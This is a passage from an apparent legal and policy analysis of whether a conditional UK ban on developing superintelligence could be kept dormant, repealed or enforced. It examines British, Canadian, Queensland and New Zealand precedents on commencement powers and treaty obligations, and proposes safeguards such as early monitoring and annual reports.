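A conditional ban would bind later ministers only once it was in force. Until then, they would have to keep considering whether to bring it into force, but could otherwise govern much as if Parliament had never passed it. A later Parliament could repeal the ban by an ordinary majority at any time. An Act of Parliament creates no international duty by itself, so other countries could hold Britain to the ban only if Britain had joined a treaty or made them a formal promise.

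### Can Parliament protect an Act from repeal?

In 1919 Parliament tried to give one of its Acts priority over others. The Act set the compensation for land that public authorities bought compulsorily, and provided that inconsistent terms elsewhere "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous terms for slum property. Ellen Street Estates, a company with property in a clearance area in east London, claimed the 1919 terms.

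The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934). The 1925 Act did not expressly repeal anything in the 1919 Act, but the two conflicted, so the later one prevailed. Lord Justice Maugham said that Parliament could not "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation".

The High Court suggested an exception in 2002, in a case about a Sunderland greengrocer who sold bananas by the pound. It said that Parliament can repeal an Act of constitutional importance only by clear words, not merely by passing a later Act that conflicts with it. Even if a court treated a ban on superintelligence as such an Act, the exception would protect it only from accidental repeal, because a government that wanted to end the ban would say so in its bill.

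Some judges have gone further and suggested that Parliament could make an Act harder to repeal. *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005) concerned the Hunting Act 2004, which became law under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 without the consent of the House of Lords. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because the Commons had used the 1911 procedure to pass it. All nine judges disagreed. Lord Steyn added that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both Houses for a particular kind of law, and that a later Parliament could not disregard this requirement. Lady Hale thought Parliament might well be able to require a special majority or a referendum. Lord Hope repeated the traditional rule that no Parliament can bind its successors.

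The judges did not need to settle this question to decide the case, so their remarks do not bind later courts. No British court has yet refused to apply an Act because it lacked a special majority that an earlier Act required. A judge who did so would be overruling both Houses and the King because of a vote by politicians who might have left office decades before.

A special-majority requirement would in any case do little to protect a conditional ban. It would make the ban hard to repeal, but if the ban were not yet in force, ministers who disliked it could leave it that way without repealing it.

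### Two Acts that were meant to last

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 stopped the Prime Minister from choosing the date of a general election. It set elections every five years unless two thirds of all MPs voted for an early one, or the government lost a confidence vote and no new government won a confidence vote within 14 days. In September and October 2019 Boris Johnson asked the Commons for an early election three times and fell short of two thirds each time.

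On 29 October 2019, Boris Johnson got his election another way. MPs passed a short bill that set the date as 12 December. It needed only a simple majority because the two-thirds rule in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 applied to motions and not to new Acts. 438 MPs voted for the bill, four more than the two-thirds rule would have required. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in March 2022.

The 2011 Act therefore held up a Prime Minister for about eight weeks when he badly wanted an election and had no majority, but it could not hold up Parliament. A ban on superintelligence, once in force, would probably also be a serious obstacle for a minority government but a minor one for a government that could count on winning a vote.

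Ministers found it easier to depart from the International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015. The Act made the Secretary of State responsible for ensuring that Britain spent 0.7 per cent of national income on overseas aid every year. In November 2020, after the pandemic had damaged the public finances, the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would spend only 0.5 per cent in 2021. The government first said it would need new legislation, then decided it would not.

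Under the 2015 Act, ministers who missed the target had to explain why to Parliament. Section 3 made this the only way to hold them to account, so a charity could not ask a court to order the spending. In July 2021 the Commons voted by 333 to 298 for financial conditions that had to be met before aid returned to 0.7 per cent. In February 2025 the next government, led by Sir Keir Starmer, announced a further cut, to 0.3 per cent by 2027, and like its predecessor it did not repeal the duty.

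An Act that gives nobody a way to enforce it may do little to restrain ministers, even when it is in force. This risk is greater for a ban's duties on ministers, such as a duty to seek a treaty, than for its criminal offences, which courts would apply directly to companies and researchers.

### Obeying an Act until Parliament repeals it

Ministers cannot suspend an Act that is in force unless Parliament has given them the power. James II claimed in the 1680s that he could suspend Acts without Parliament's consent, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared this illegal.

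New Zealand inherited the English Bill of Rights' ban on suspending laws without Parliament's consent, and its courts applied it to a prime minister in 1976. Robert Muldoon had won an election after promising to abolish a compulsory pension scheme. Within weeks he announced that people could stop contributing at once and that Parliament would repeal the scheme later. In *Fitzgerald v Muldoon*, brought by a contributor, Chief Justice Wild ruled the announcement illegal, although he expected Parliament to repeal the scheme. He put off any further order for six months to give it time to do so. The ruling does not bind British courts, but it rests on the same clause of the Bill of Rights.

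Prosecutors cannot promise exemptions either. In 2001 Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to guarantee not to prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The House of Lords held that the Director had no power to give the guarantee, and Lord Bingham cited the Bill of Rights.

If the ban were in force, an AI company could not safely rely on a minister's assurance that nobody would enforce it. English law sets no general time limit on prosecuting serious crimes, so a company that broke the ban under one government could face trial under the next. Ministers could still weaken the ban by cutting the regulator's budget or neglecting the technical rules, but a company that broke it would still risk prosecution.

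A company would not be liable under a ban that had not been commenced, and it would not become liable later for work it had already done unless Parliament backdated the ban. A minister would need an Act to lift the ban once it was in force, but could keep it from taking effect by not signing the commencement order.

Parliament can also give ministers the power to suspend an Act. Section 88 of the Coronavirus Act 2020 let them suspend many of its provisions and revive them later. The drafters of a conditional ban might want a similar power, because without it British companies would remain under the ban even if the United States and China abandoned theirs. But a broad power would also make it easy for a later government to suspend a ban it disliked. A power that applied only if a named country repealed its own ban would carry less risk.

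### Between the order and the appointed day

A minister can revoke a signed commencement order before the appointed day. Under section 14 of the Interpretation Act 1978, a power to make regulations or orders normally includes a power to revoke or amend them. The minister must follow the same procedure as for making them, which is usually just a signature.

Once the commencement date arrives, a minister cannot take the provision out of force by revoking the order. The order only fixed the date, and from then on the provision has effect because Parliament enacted it. If revocation could undo that, ministers could use their commencement powers to repeal Acts.

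The gap between appointing a start date and reaching it matters most when the government changes. Suppose a minister certified in March that other countries had banned superintelligence and appointed 1 September as the start of the British ban. If a party that opposed the ban took office after a June election, the new minister could revoke the regulations in July. Revocation would be much harder to defend if the Act imposed a duty to start the ban by a deadline. Section 14 of the Interpretation Act 1978 implies a power to revoke regulations unless the Act that authorises them shows a contrary intention. A duty to start the ban would be pointless if the minister could set a start date and then cancel it.

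### Prisoner releases in 2026

The government used this gap in the summer of 2026. Ministers had set 2 September as the start date for earlier release under the Sentencing Act 2026, but Andy Burnham halted the changes within days of becoming Prime Minister. His party had been in office when Parliament passed the Act in January, so a "later government" can be formed by the same party.

The pause lasted about a month. On 4 August the government announced that the releases would go ahead in October but exclude people serving sentences for rape, serious child sex offences or grooming offences. Burnham "wanted to go even further" (Prime Minister's Office, *Rape, serious child sex and grooming offences barred from sentencing changes*, 2026), but adult male prisons were 98 per cent full and going further would have risked their collapse. On 30 August he added unlawful killing and historic child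 sex offences to the exclusions (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes*, 2026).

Ministers told Parliament about the revised arrangements on 1 September, the day before the original start date, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Updated guide explains latest Sentencing Act changes* (2026). Releases would now begin on 1 October. Prisons would release people in ten groups, the last on 8 June 2027, Neilson writes in *Early release and the progression model*, a blog post for the Howard League, a charity that campaigns for fewer people in prison. Officials estimated that 4,500 people then in prison would leave early under the scheme and that the new exclusions would rule out another 1,400.

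The exclusions raise a harder constitutional question than the delay. Parliament had debated the release of violent and sexual offenders before it passed the Act. Ministers then narrowed the scheme through commencement regulations, which neither House has to approve. *Prisoner release*, published by the Hansard Society on 22 September, asks whether ministers should have to go back to Parliament if they mean the exclusions to be permanent.

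Section 49 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* lets ministers appoint different days "for different purposes or areas", which is presumably how they started the scheme for some offences and not others. This wording is standard, but it could seriously weaken a ban on superintelligence. A minister could start the ban for companies but not for work done for the armed forces, or for new projects but not existing ones, and describe the rest as merely postponed.

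About a dozen other sections of the Sentencing Act came into force automatically under section 49(4), two months after the Act was passed. They included section 1, under which courts should normally suspend prison sentences of a year or less. These sections had been in force for months when Burnham took office, and he would have needed another Act to undo them.

A shortage of prison places probably did more than the law to bring about the releases. Hewson (2026), in *PRT comment*, quotes Pia Sinha, chief executive of the Prison Reform Trust. She thought early release was "absolutely necessary" to avoid another capacity crisis and warned that the exclusions made one more likely. A government that postponed a ban on superintelligence would face no such immediate shortage.

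### The free speech Act

In 2024 a new government went further and tried to stop almost all of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, passed under the Conservatives. The Act gave universities in England stronger duties to protect lawful speech, and created a complaints scheme and a right to sue. On 25 April 2024 ministers made *The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations* (2024), which set 1 August as the start date for most of the remaining provisions.

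Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. Three weeks later, the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, cancelled the start date for the main provisions of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, seven days before they were due to take effect. Her instrument, *The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 (Commencement No. 2) (Revocation)* (2024), had only one operative sentence. She could not use the same method to undo sections already in force. *Revoking the revocation of the free speech act commencement*, an article on the higher education news site Wonkhe, noted that the provisions on reporting overseas funding and on the post of free speech director stayed in force.

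The government explained the decision in *Free Speech Act* (2024), a post on the education department's Education Hub blog. The post said that vulnerable groups feared the rules would harm students' welfare, that the government "will no longer be bringing it into force", and that Phillipson would consider options including repeal. The statement closely resembled the sentence in Michael Howard's white paper that had helped to lose him the Fire Brigades Union case, but it left the long-term decision open.

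The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, began a legal challenge. Its solicitors sent the government a formal warning on 1 August 2024, the day the provisions were due to start (Sharpe Pritchard, *Pre action Protocol Letter to the Secretary of State for Education*, 2024). According to 11KBW (2025), its barristers' chambers, the group argued that Phillipson had revoked the regulations for an improper purpose and had not properly considered the effect on equality. A judge allowed the case to go ahead quickly, with a hearing on 23 January 2025.

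About a week before that hearing, the government announced that it would commence most of the Act after all. Mr Justice Chamberlain kept the case open and required the government to explain its position by 1 July. Universities' main duties came into force on 1 August 2025, exactly a year late, under *The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations* (2025).

The rest has come more slowly and in a changed form. Ministers said on 20 April 2026 that the complaints scheme would start on 1 September for staff and visiting speakers but not for students, who could already use another complaints body (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education*, 2026). The Office for Students opened the scheme on that date, according to its *OfS launches freedom of speech complaints scheme* (2026). New conditions that universities must meet to stay registered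 will follow in April 2027. Phillipson accepted in *The future of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023* that she would have to "return to Parliament" over the parts she did not want at all.

The litigation appears to have ended without a judgment on whether the revocation was lawful. An article by the campaigners' solicitors in Local Government Lawyer reports that the judge ordered the Education Secretary to pay their client's costs. It says he found that the claim had caused the government's change of position, or at least materially accelerated it, and noted evidence that the revocation was not meant to be merely temporary.

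The Free Speech Union's *Education Secretary wasted £500,000 of taxpayers' money* (2026) puts the award at £353,748. It says documents disclosed in the case showed that officials had been told to have an instrument ready to pause the Act "on day one". If this account from the winning side is accurate, the department had planned the revocation before the new minister had time to review the Act.

Campaigners for a superintelligence ban could take some encouragement from this. The case achieved more than the armed forces challenge of 2022, probably because Phillipson had publicly stopped an Act a week before it was due to start and her officials' documents were apparently unhelpful to her. A more careful minister could have postponed the date by six months and promised a review, leaving a court much less to examine.

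### Could ministers support superintelligence research in the meantime?

While the ban was not in force, a company could lawfully try to build superintelligence in Britain, and the government could probably help it. Ministers have statutory powers to fund scientific research and support industry, and a ban not yet in force would not remove those powers.

The Fire Brigades Union rule that ministers may not use other powers to make a dormant Act unusable might not prevent a government from funding research that an uncommenced ban would prohibit. Howard's tariff meant dismantling the old compensation board, but a research grant would not stop a minister from commencing the ban the next day. The laboratory would then have to end the work.

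A permanent national programme would be easier to challenge, because the government might later cite the cost of closing it as a reason not to start the ban. Campaigners could also argue that the programme's success would defeat the Act completely, since a ban on developing superintelligence would be of little use once someone in Britain had developed it. A court would probably accept that argument more readily if ministers had openly set out to build superintelligence than if they had funded general AI research that might lead to it.

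A company might ask ministers to promise not to bring the ban into force until it had recovered its investment, but the promise would give it little protection. In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), Britain had assured the owners of a neutral Swedish ship during the First World War that the ship would be free to leave port if it brought approved cargo. The government then refused to let it leave. The court held that the government could not use a contract to limit its future freedom of action in a matter concerning the welfare of the state. Later judges have doubted how widely that rule applies to ordinary commercial contracts, and a company might still win compensation. But a minister has no power to give up by agreement a discretion that Parliament has given to every future holder of the office.

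### Duties to other countries

A dormant Act gives foreign governments nothing to enforce. If Parliament passed a conditional ban on superintelligence and a British minister refused to bring it into force after the United States and China had passed their own bans, those two countries could complain that Britain had misled them, but not that it had broken international law.

Ratifying a treaty would bind later governments under international law, because the obligation belongs to the state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a country to carry out in good faith the treaties in force for it, and the country cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. If Britain ratified a treaty against superintelligence and a later Parliament repealed the British ban, companies in Britain could lawfully resume work, but Britain would be in breach of the treaty.

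British judges would still apply the repeal. In *Cheney v Conn* (1968), a taxpayer objected to paying income tax because some of the money would go towards nuclear weapons, which he said breached the Geneva Conventions. The judge held that an Act of Parliament prevails over a treaty in a British court. Britain has also remained in breach of a treaty for years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2011, MPs voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The Council of Europe, which supervises compliance, closed the case only in 2018, after Britain made modest administrative changes.

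A treaty can create a weaker duty even before it is in force. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A country that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, unless that is unduly delayed. Britain ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in 1998, so any international restraint on British testing comes from that ratification, not from the dormant Nuclear Explosions Act. After more than 28 years, a government that wanted to test could argue that the treaty's entry into force had been unduly delayed.

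A government can occasionally bind its country without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had made them to the whole world, intending to be bound. A British conditional ban would probably not count as such a promise, since Parliament does not negotiate for Britain when it makes law. But if the Prime Minister told the United Nations that Britain would start its ban within 30 days of the United States and China adopting theirs, those two countries might have a legal claim that the Act alone would not give them. The exact words would matter, and governments are usually careful to avoid such commitments.

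Most arms control treaties also allow a country to leave. The test ban treaty requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify withdrawal. British ministers can usually give notice of withdrawal without an Act of Parliament. However, in the 2017 case on leaving the European Union, the Supreme Court held that they need an Act where withdrawal would itself change domestic law.

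How far a ban on superintelligence bound a later government would depend on how Parliament had linked the ban to the treaty. If the treaty only brought the ban into force, a later government could withdraw from the treaty without Parliament's approval, but the ban would continue until Parliament repealed it. If the Act made the ban last only while Britain remained in the treaty, withdrawal would immediately legalise the banned work. In that case, ministers might need Parliament's authority before giving notice of withdrawal, unless the Act clearly allowed them to leave without it.

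## What would stop a conditional ban from lying dormant?

Parliament could not guarantee that a conditional ban would ever start, because that would depend partly on foreign governments. But it could make it harder for British ministers to add their own delays. The most useful safeguards would be monitoring powers that start at once, regular reports on what other countries have done, and a compulsory vote if a minister will not certify that the reciprocity condition is met. Canada and Queensland have general rules against dormant laws, but neither suits a conditional ban, because Canada's could repeal it while other countries were still negotiating and Queensland's could start it without them.

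### Lord Norton's proposals

When Lord Norton raised uncommenced legislation in the Lords in 2013, he blamed Parliament as much as ministers. He said members debate what a bill will do but treat its final clauses as standard wording that needs little thought. He asked why Parliament should give ministers an open-ended power to bring an Act into force.

In 1999 William Hague, then the Conservative leader, set up a Commission to Strengthen Parliament, chaired by Norton. Its report the next year recommended that any section not in force five years after Royal Assent should cease to have effect, an idea it took from a bill of Lord Cranborne's. Lord Brooke, another member of the commission, compared this to planning permission, which lapses if not used in time, in the 2013 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Lord Cormack wanted a stricter rule, under which a law would lapse if it was not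 in force by the end of the Parliament that passed it. He also wanted a joint committee of both Houses to oversee commencement orders.

Norton returned to the subject in a recent article for the *Journal of International and Comparative Law*. According to the Hansard Society, he proposed moving commencement clauses from the end of bills to the beginning, making ministers report regularly on uncommenced provisions and explain long delays, and setting them a deadline for bringing provisions into force.

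Australia and New Zealand already put the commencement clause just after an Act's title. This may help members notice a clause they would otherwise skip, but they would notice the reciprocity condition in a ban on superintelligence anyway, because it would probably be the most disputed part of the bill. The Easter Act is still dormant even though MPs argued at length over its commencement clause.

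The time limit matters more, and its effect depends on what happens when ministers miss it. In 2000 the commission said the law should then lapse. That would give a minister who wants the law a reason to bring it into force in time, but a minister who dislikes it could let it lapse by doing nothing.

### Why ministers want flexibility

Lord Gardiner, replying for the government in 2013, agreed that provisions should not in principle stay uncommenced for long. But he said governments had always decided commencement case by case, because industry might need time to adjust or ministers might want to start a law in one area first. He thought a fixed period could be "unduly restrictive or possibly counterproductive", since circumstances might change and Parliament could lose a law merely because people had not yet agreed on the details.

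Gardiner objected that Cormack's rule would make legislating very difficult towards the end of a Parliament, which Cormack called "very good". Gardiner accepted that time limits suited some Acts, such as when businesses needed to know that dormant rules would not suddenly apply to them, but the government had no precise plans for reform.

Lord McIntosh had also rejected a general time limit in 1997, when the Lords debated the government's list of uncommenced provisions. One of his reasons, that some Acts cannot start until countries have ratified a convention, applies directly to a conditional ban. Lord Nathan, who had asked for the limit, thought international developments were a risk for all legislation and did not justify a power without an end date. But according to Hansard, he accepted exceptional cases, such as those involving "long and difficult negotiations", if ministers explained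 them to Parliament and reviewed them, perhaps every year.

Nathan's exception suits a conditional ban better than a fixed deadline does, because ministers cannot know when the United States and China will act but can explain each year why they have not yet brought the ban into force.

### Canada's rule: repeal after about ten years

In 2001 a constituent asked the Canadian senator Tommy Banks why an Act setting up a heritage languages institute had never come into force. Banks found several other Acts like it and introduced a series of bills to deal with them. The last bill became the Parliament of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2008).

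Each year the justice minister must give both Houses a list of Acts and provisions whose start date the government has not yet set. The list covers those that received Royal Assent at least nine years before the previous 31 December. At the end of the year, the law repeals everything on the list unless it has come into force or either House has voted to keep it. A vote saves a provision for only one year, so it returns to the next list.

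The rule cleared much of the backlog. Western Australian drafter Sonja Zivak reports in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal that the first list, in 2011, contained 45 Acts. The first notice of repeals, in February 2012, listed 32, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Statutes Repeal Act (Canada)* (2024). The annual list was down to 18 Acts by 2019, and the Department of Justice Canada's *2026 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* (2026) also lists 18.

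For years the Senate approved the government's requests to keep provisions without discussing them much, usually just before the Christmas break. One senator called this a "bad habit" in a question recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2023). A committee then began to question officials. In 2024 it heard from 14 departments, one of which wanted more time to consult other departments about a procurement law passed in 2005.

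Soon after those hearings, the transport minister brought three dormant sections into force. A senator who had pushed for the hearings credited them with this result, according to the Senate of Canada's debate record, *Statutes Repeal Act* (2024). The justice department had also carried out further reviews in the meantime, so the hearings may not have been the only cause.

Canada has also applied the rule to a criminal ban whose commencement depends on other countries. The Parliament of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) would make testing a nuclear weapon a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. It depends on the same treaty as Britain's dormant Act of that year. The Senate of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2025) records that when the government asked for another year's delay in December 2025, Senator Pat Duncan explained, "We are simply waiting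 on others".

The nuclear Act was still on the statute book, and still not in force, in October 2026. Since repeal is automatic, one House or the other must have voted to keep it every year for more than a decade. It is on the 2026 list too, so it will be repealed on 31 December unless it comes into force or a House votes to keep it. Canada's procedure has therefore preserved a treaty-dependent law without bringing it any closer to commencement. Senators can embarrass a department that has spent 20 years on internal consultation, but they cannot make the United States or China ratify a treaty.

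A similar British rule would let a government get rid of a conditional ban without a repeal Act. It could let the ban lapse by not asking for an extension, as Canadian ministers did with parts of seven Acts in 2025. Supporters of the ban would then have to win a vote in one House every year. They might manage it in the Lords, where governments often lack a majority, but the ban would end the first year they failed.

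A shorter period with no saving vote, like the five years proposed in 2000, would be worse. An AI company could plan around the expiry date, and a foreign government might doubt that the British ban would still exist by the time its own was ready. But a lapse would prevent a definition of superintelligence written in 2027 from becoming criminal law in 2045, when it might make little sense.

### Queensland's rule: an automatic start after a year

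Queensland takes the opposite approach and brings dormant laws into force automatically. Under section 15DA of its *Acts Interpretation Act 1954*, if an Act leaves its start date to the government and has not started within a year of Royal Assent, it starts the next day. During that year, ministers can extend the period by regulation to no more than two years from Assent. The rule covers laws passed since the start of 1995, and any Act can expressly opt out.

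Queensland's government used the extension to postpone the automatic start of its Property Law Act 2023, a major reform, by a year from 3 November 2024, according to Mondaq's *Queensland Government delays commencement of new property laws*. The extension gives ministers some of the flexibility that Gardiner wanted, but they can use it only once, and after two years they need Parliament to act to keep the law from starting.

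Australia's federal Parliament gets a similar result by writing an automatic start date into individual Acts, usually six or 12 months after Assent. Zivak thinks this has almost eliminated uncommenced federal legislation. She prefers it to Queensland's method because people can see the deadline in the Act itself, without needing to know about a general law on interpretation.

The effect on a conditional ban depends on which rule applies. Suppose the ban received Royal Assent on 1 March 2027 and left its start date to ministers, and no foreign government acted.

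| Rule | What happens if nobody intervenes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Usual British practice | The ban stays dormant | No limit |
| Queensland | The ban starts | 2 March 2028, or 2 March 2029 with the longest extension |
| Lord Cormack's proposal | The ban lapses | By July 2029, when this Parliament must end |
| The 2000 commission's proposal | The ban lapses | 1 March 2032 |
| Canada | The ban lapses | 31 December 2037 |

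Queensland's rule would turn the conditional ban into an unconditional one with a delay of a year or two. People who want Britain to act first, like Alex Sobel, would welcome that. But a government that had accepted the ban only because other countries would have to join would insist on opting out of the rule. An automatic start would also weaken any bargain in which Britain offered to stop if other countries did, because they would know Britain was going to stop anyway.

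Zivak sees a related problem with laws that depend on treaties. If they start automatically, they may refer to a treaty that does not exist or is not in force, so she suggests that automatic repeal may be the better choice. Repeal would clear the unused law from the statute book, but it would not help anyone who wanted the law to take effect.

The Canadian and Queensland rules apply only where the government has to fix the commencement date. They do not appear to cover a clause that starts a ban automatically when a treaty enters into force. If the treaty never took effect, such a ban could stay dormant indefinitely under either rule.

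### Monitoring first, prohibition later

Parliament could avoid choosing between an early start and a lapse by splitting the Act. Powers to monitor companies would start soon after Royal Assent. Companies would have to report large purchases of computing capacity, for example, and get a licence before training the most powerful models. Only the offence of developing or operating superintelligence would wait for other countries.

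Canada did not do this with its nuclear Act. Besides banning tests, the Act would require anyone who sets off a chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more to report it within seven days, and would let ministers demand information. Those provisions are dormant too, although a mining company could report a large blast whether or not China had ratified the treaty.

For superintelligence, early monitoring would be useful even if the prohibition never started, because the government would learn who was doing the most advanced work in Britain. It would also have a working regulator when other countries acted, so ministers could not ask for another two years to recruit one. Foreign governments would have better evidence that Britain could enforce its side of an agreement.

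ControlAI's draft would need more than a new commencement clause to work this way. Its inspectors need a reasonable suspicion of the main offence to enter premises, which they could not have before that offence was in force. Parliament would have to give them a separate reason to enter, such as checking a company's reports.

Parliament would also have to limit the regulator's power to refuse licences. If the regulator could refuse one simply because the work might lead to superintelligence, ministers could impose the ban before its conditions were met. The 1922 bill on private warships is a useful precedent because it let the Admiralty refuse a licence only where the Washington treaty required it. Until the AI ban took effect, the regulator would be able to refuse licences to companies that withheld information or ignored safety precautions, but not to companies openly doing work that was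 still legal.

If ministers can start parts of an Act separately, they may start its powers without its safeguards. In a Canadian case from 1970, the government had started new rules on drink-driving but left out the part that gave accused people a right to a specimen of their own breath. A majority of the Supreme Court allowed this because Parliament had let the government start any of the provisions separately. Four judges dissented because they thought the government had in effect amended the law. Zivak recommends linking safeguards to the powers they control, so that ministers cannot start one without the other. In a British Act, companies' rights of appeal and protection for their trade secrets should start on the same day as the inspections.

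The main drawbacks would be the public expense of the regulator and the paperwork for companies, perhaps for many years before any ban. A licence could also make the work look officially approved. Ministers could cite the monitoring as proof that the danger was under control, which would give them a reason to leave the prohibition dormant.

### Regulations written in advance

A minister might reasonably delay the ban because the technical rules were not ready. Parliament could remove that reason by requiring ministers to publish draft regulations within, say, six months of Royal Assent and to update them every year.

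Queensland's law gives a broader power than Britain's to make appointments and regulations before an Act starts, but nothing done under that power creates a right or a liability until the relevant provision starts. A British ban could copy that protection, so that a company could study the rules before it could be punished under them. Zivak also cites the legal writer Alec Samuels, who proposed that ministers outline their planned regulations as early as possible, give a timetable and report on progress.

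Advance drafting would help negotiations too, because American and Chinese officials could compare the British rules with their own before any of them took effect. But rules about AI go out of date quickly, so officials and companies would have to keep revising rules that might never apply. A minister who wanted to delay could also keep reopening the consultation. Requiring a complete set of rules, even if imperfect, to be ready at all times would make that harder.

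### Reports on foreign progress

New Zealand has an annual report on dormant provisions, and the Australian Senate's standing orders similarly require ministers to report on Australia's. Neither system requires ministers to bring those provisions into force. A report on a conditional ban would need to cover more, because the cause of the delay could be in the UK or abroad.

The report should therefore cover other countries' bans and Britain's own preparations separately. One part would state whether each country named in the Act had passed a ban, when the ban took effect and what was known about its enforcement. The other would list what Britain still had to do, such as hiring inspectors or finishing the regulations. Otherwise, a minister could blame China for a delay caused by the Home Office.

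Canada's experience suggests that it helps to let a committee question the officials who write the report. In 2024 the Senate's legal committee complained of long delays on matters that seemed to be within the government's control. Officials find such delays hard to defend, but they can fully justify a delay while they are waiting on others.

A report could also help campaigners in court. If a minister refused to certify after reporting that the United States and China had passed matching bans, a judge could compare the minister's reasons with that official record.

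Writing the reports would take little work. Deciding what to publish would be harder, because accusing a foreign government of cheating could damage negotiations or expose an intelligence source. Ministers could give the sensitive evidence to the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, but other MPs and the public would then have to trust that committee's judgement. The reports could also become routine, as the annual answers about Easter did.

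### A vote if the minister will not certify

The duty clause described earlier sets a deadline for starting the ban after certification, but none for certifying. A compulsory vote could fill that gap:

> *Illustration.* If, within 60 days of laying an annual report, the Secretary of State has not certified that the reciprocity condition is met, the Secretary of State must move a motion in the House of Commons on whether it is met. If the House resolves that it is met, the Secretary of State must certify this within seven days.

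The vote would follow every annual report, whatever the report contained. If the vote were held only when the minister accepted that foreign bans existed, the minister could avoid it by writing a cautious report.

A government with a secure majority would normally win the vote, so it would matter most under a minority government or if enough of the governing party's MPs supported the ban. Even when the government won, it would have to defend the delay in public, and each MP's vote would be on record.

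Canada lets either House save a dormant law from repeal, but letting the Lords alone bring the ban into force would be hard to justify. Saving a law keeps things as they are, whereas starting this ban would expose people to life imprisonment on the decision of an unelected chamber.

The Commons would also be a poor judge of the facts. MPs would know less than ministers about Chinese enforcement, and many would vote according to whether they liked the ban. A majority that wanted it badly enough could declare the condition met when it was not, leaving Britain to act alone under a law meant to prevent that. A company might find such a vote harder to challenge than a minister's certificate, because courts do not question proceedings in Parliament. The Act could reduce the risk by allowing the vote only when every named country had a ban legally in force. A court could check that against the official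 texts, and MPs would judge only whether enforcement was good enough.

A lost vote could make the ban's position worse, because a minister challenged in court for failing to certify could then add to his or her own reasons that the elected House agreed. Judges already reluctant to second-guess ministers on foreign affairs would be even less likely to intervene after such a vote.
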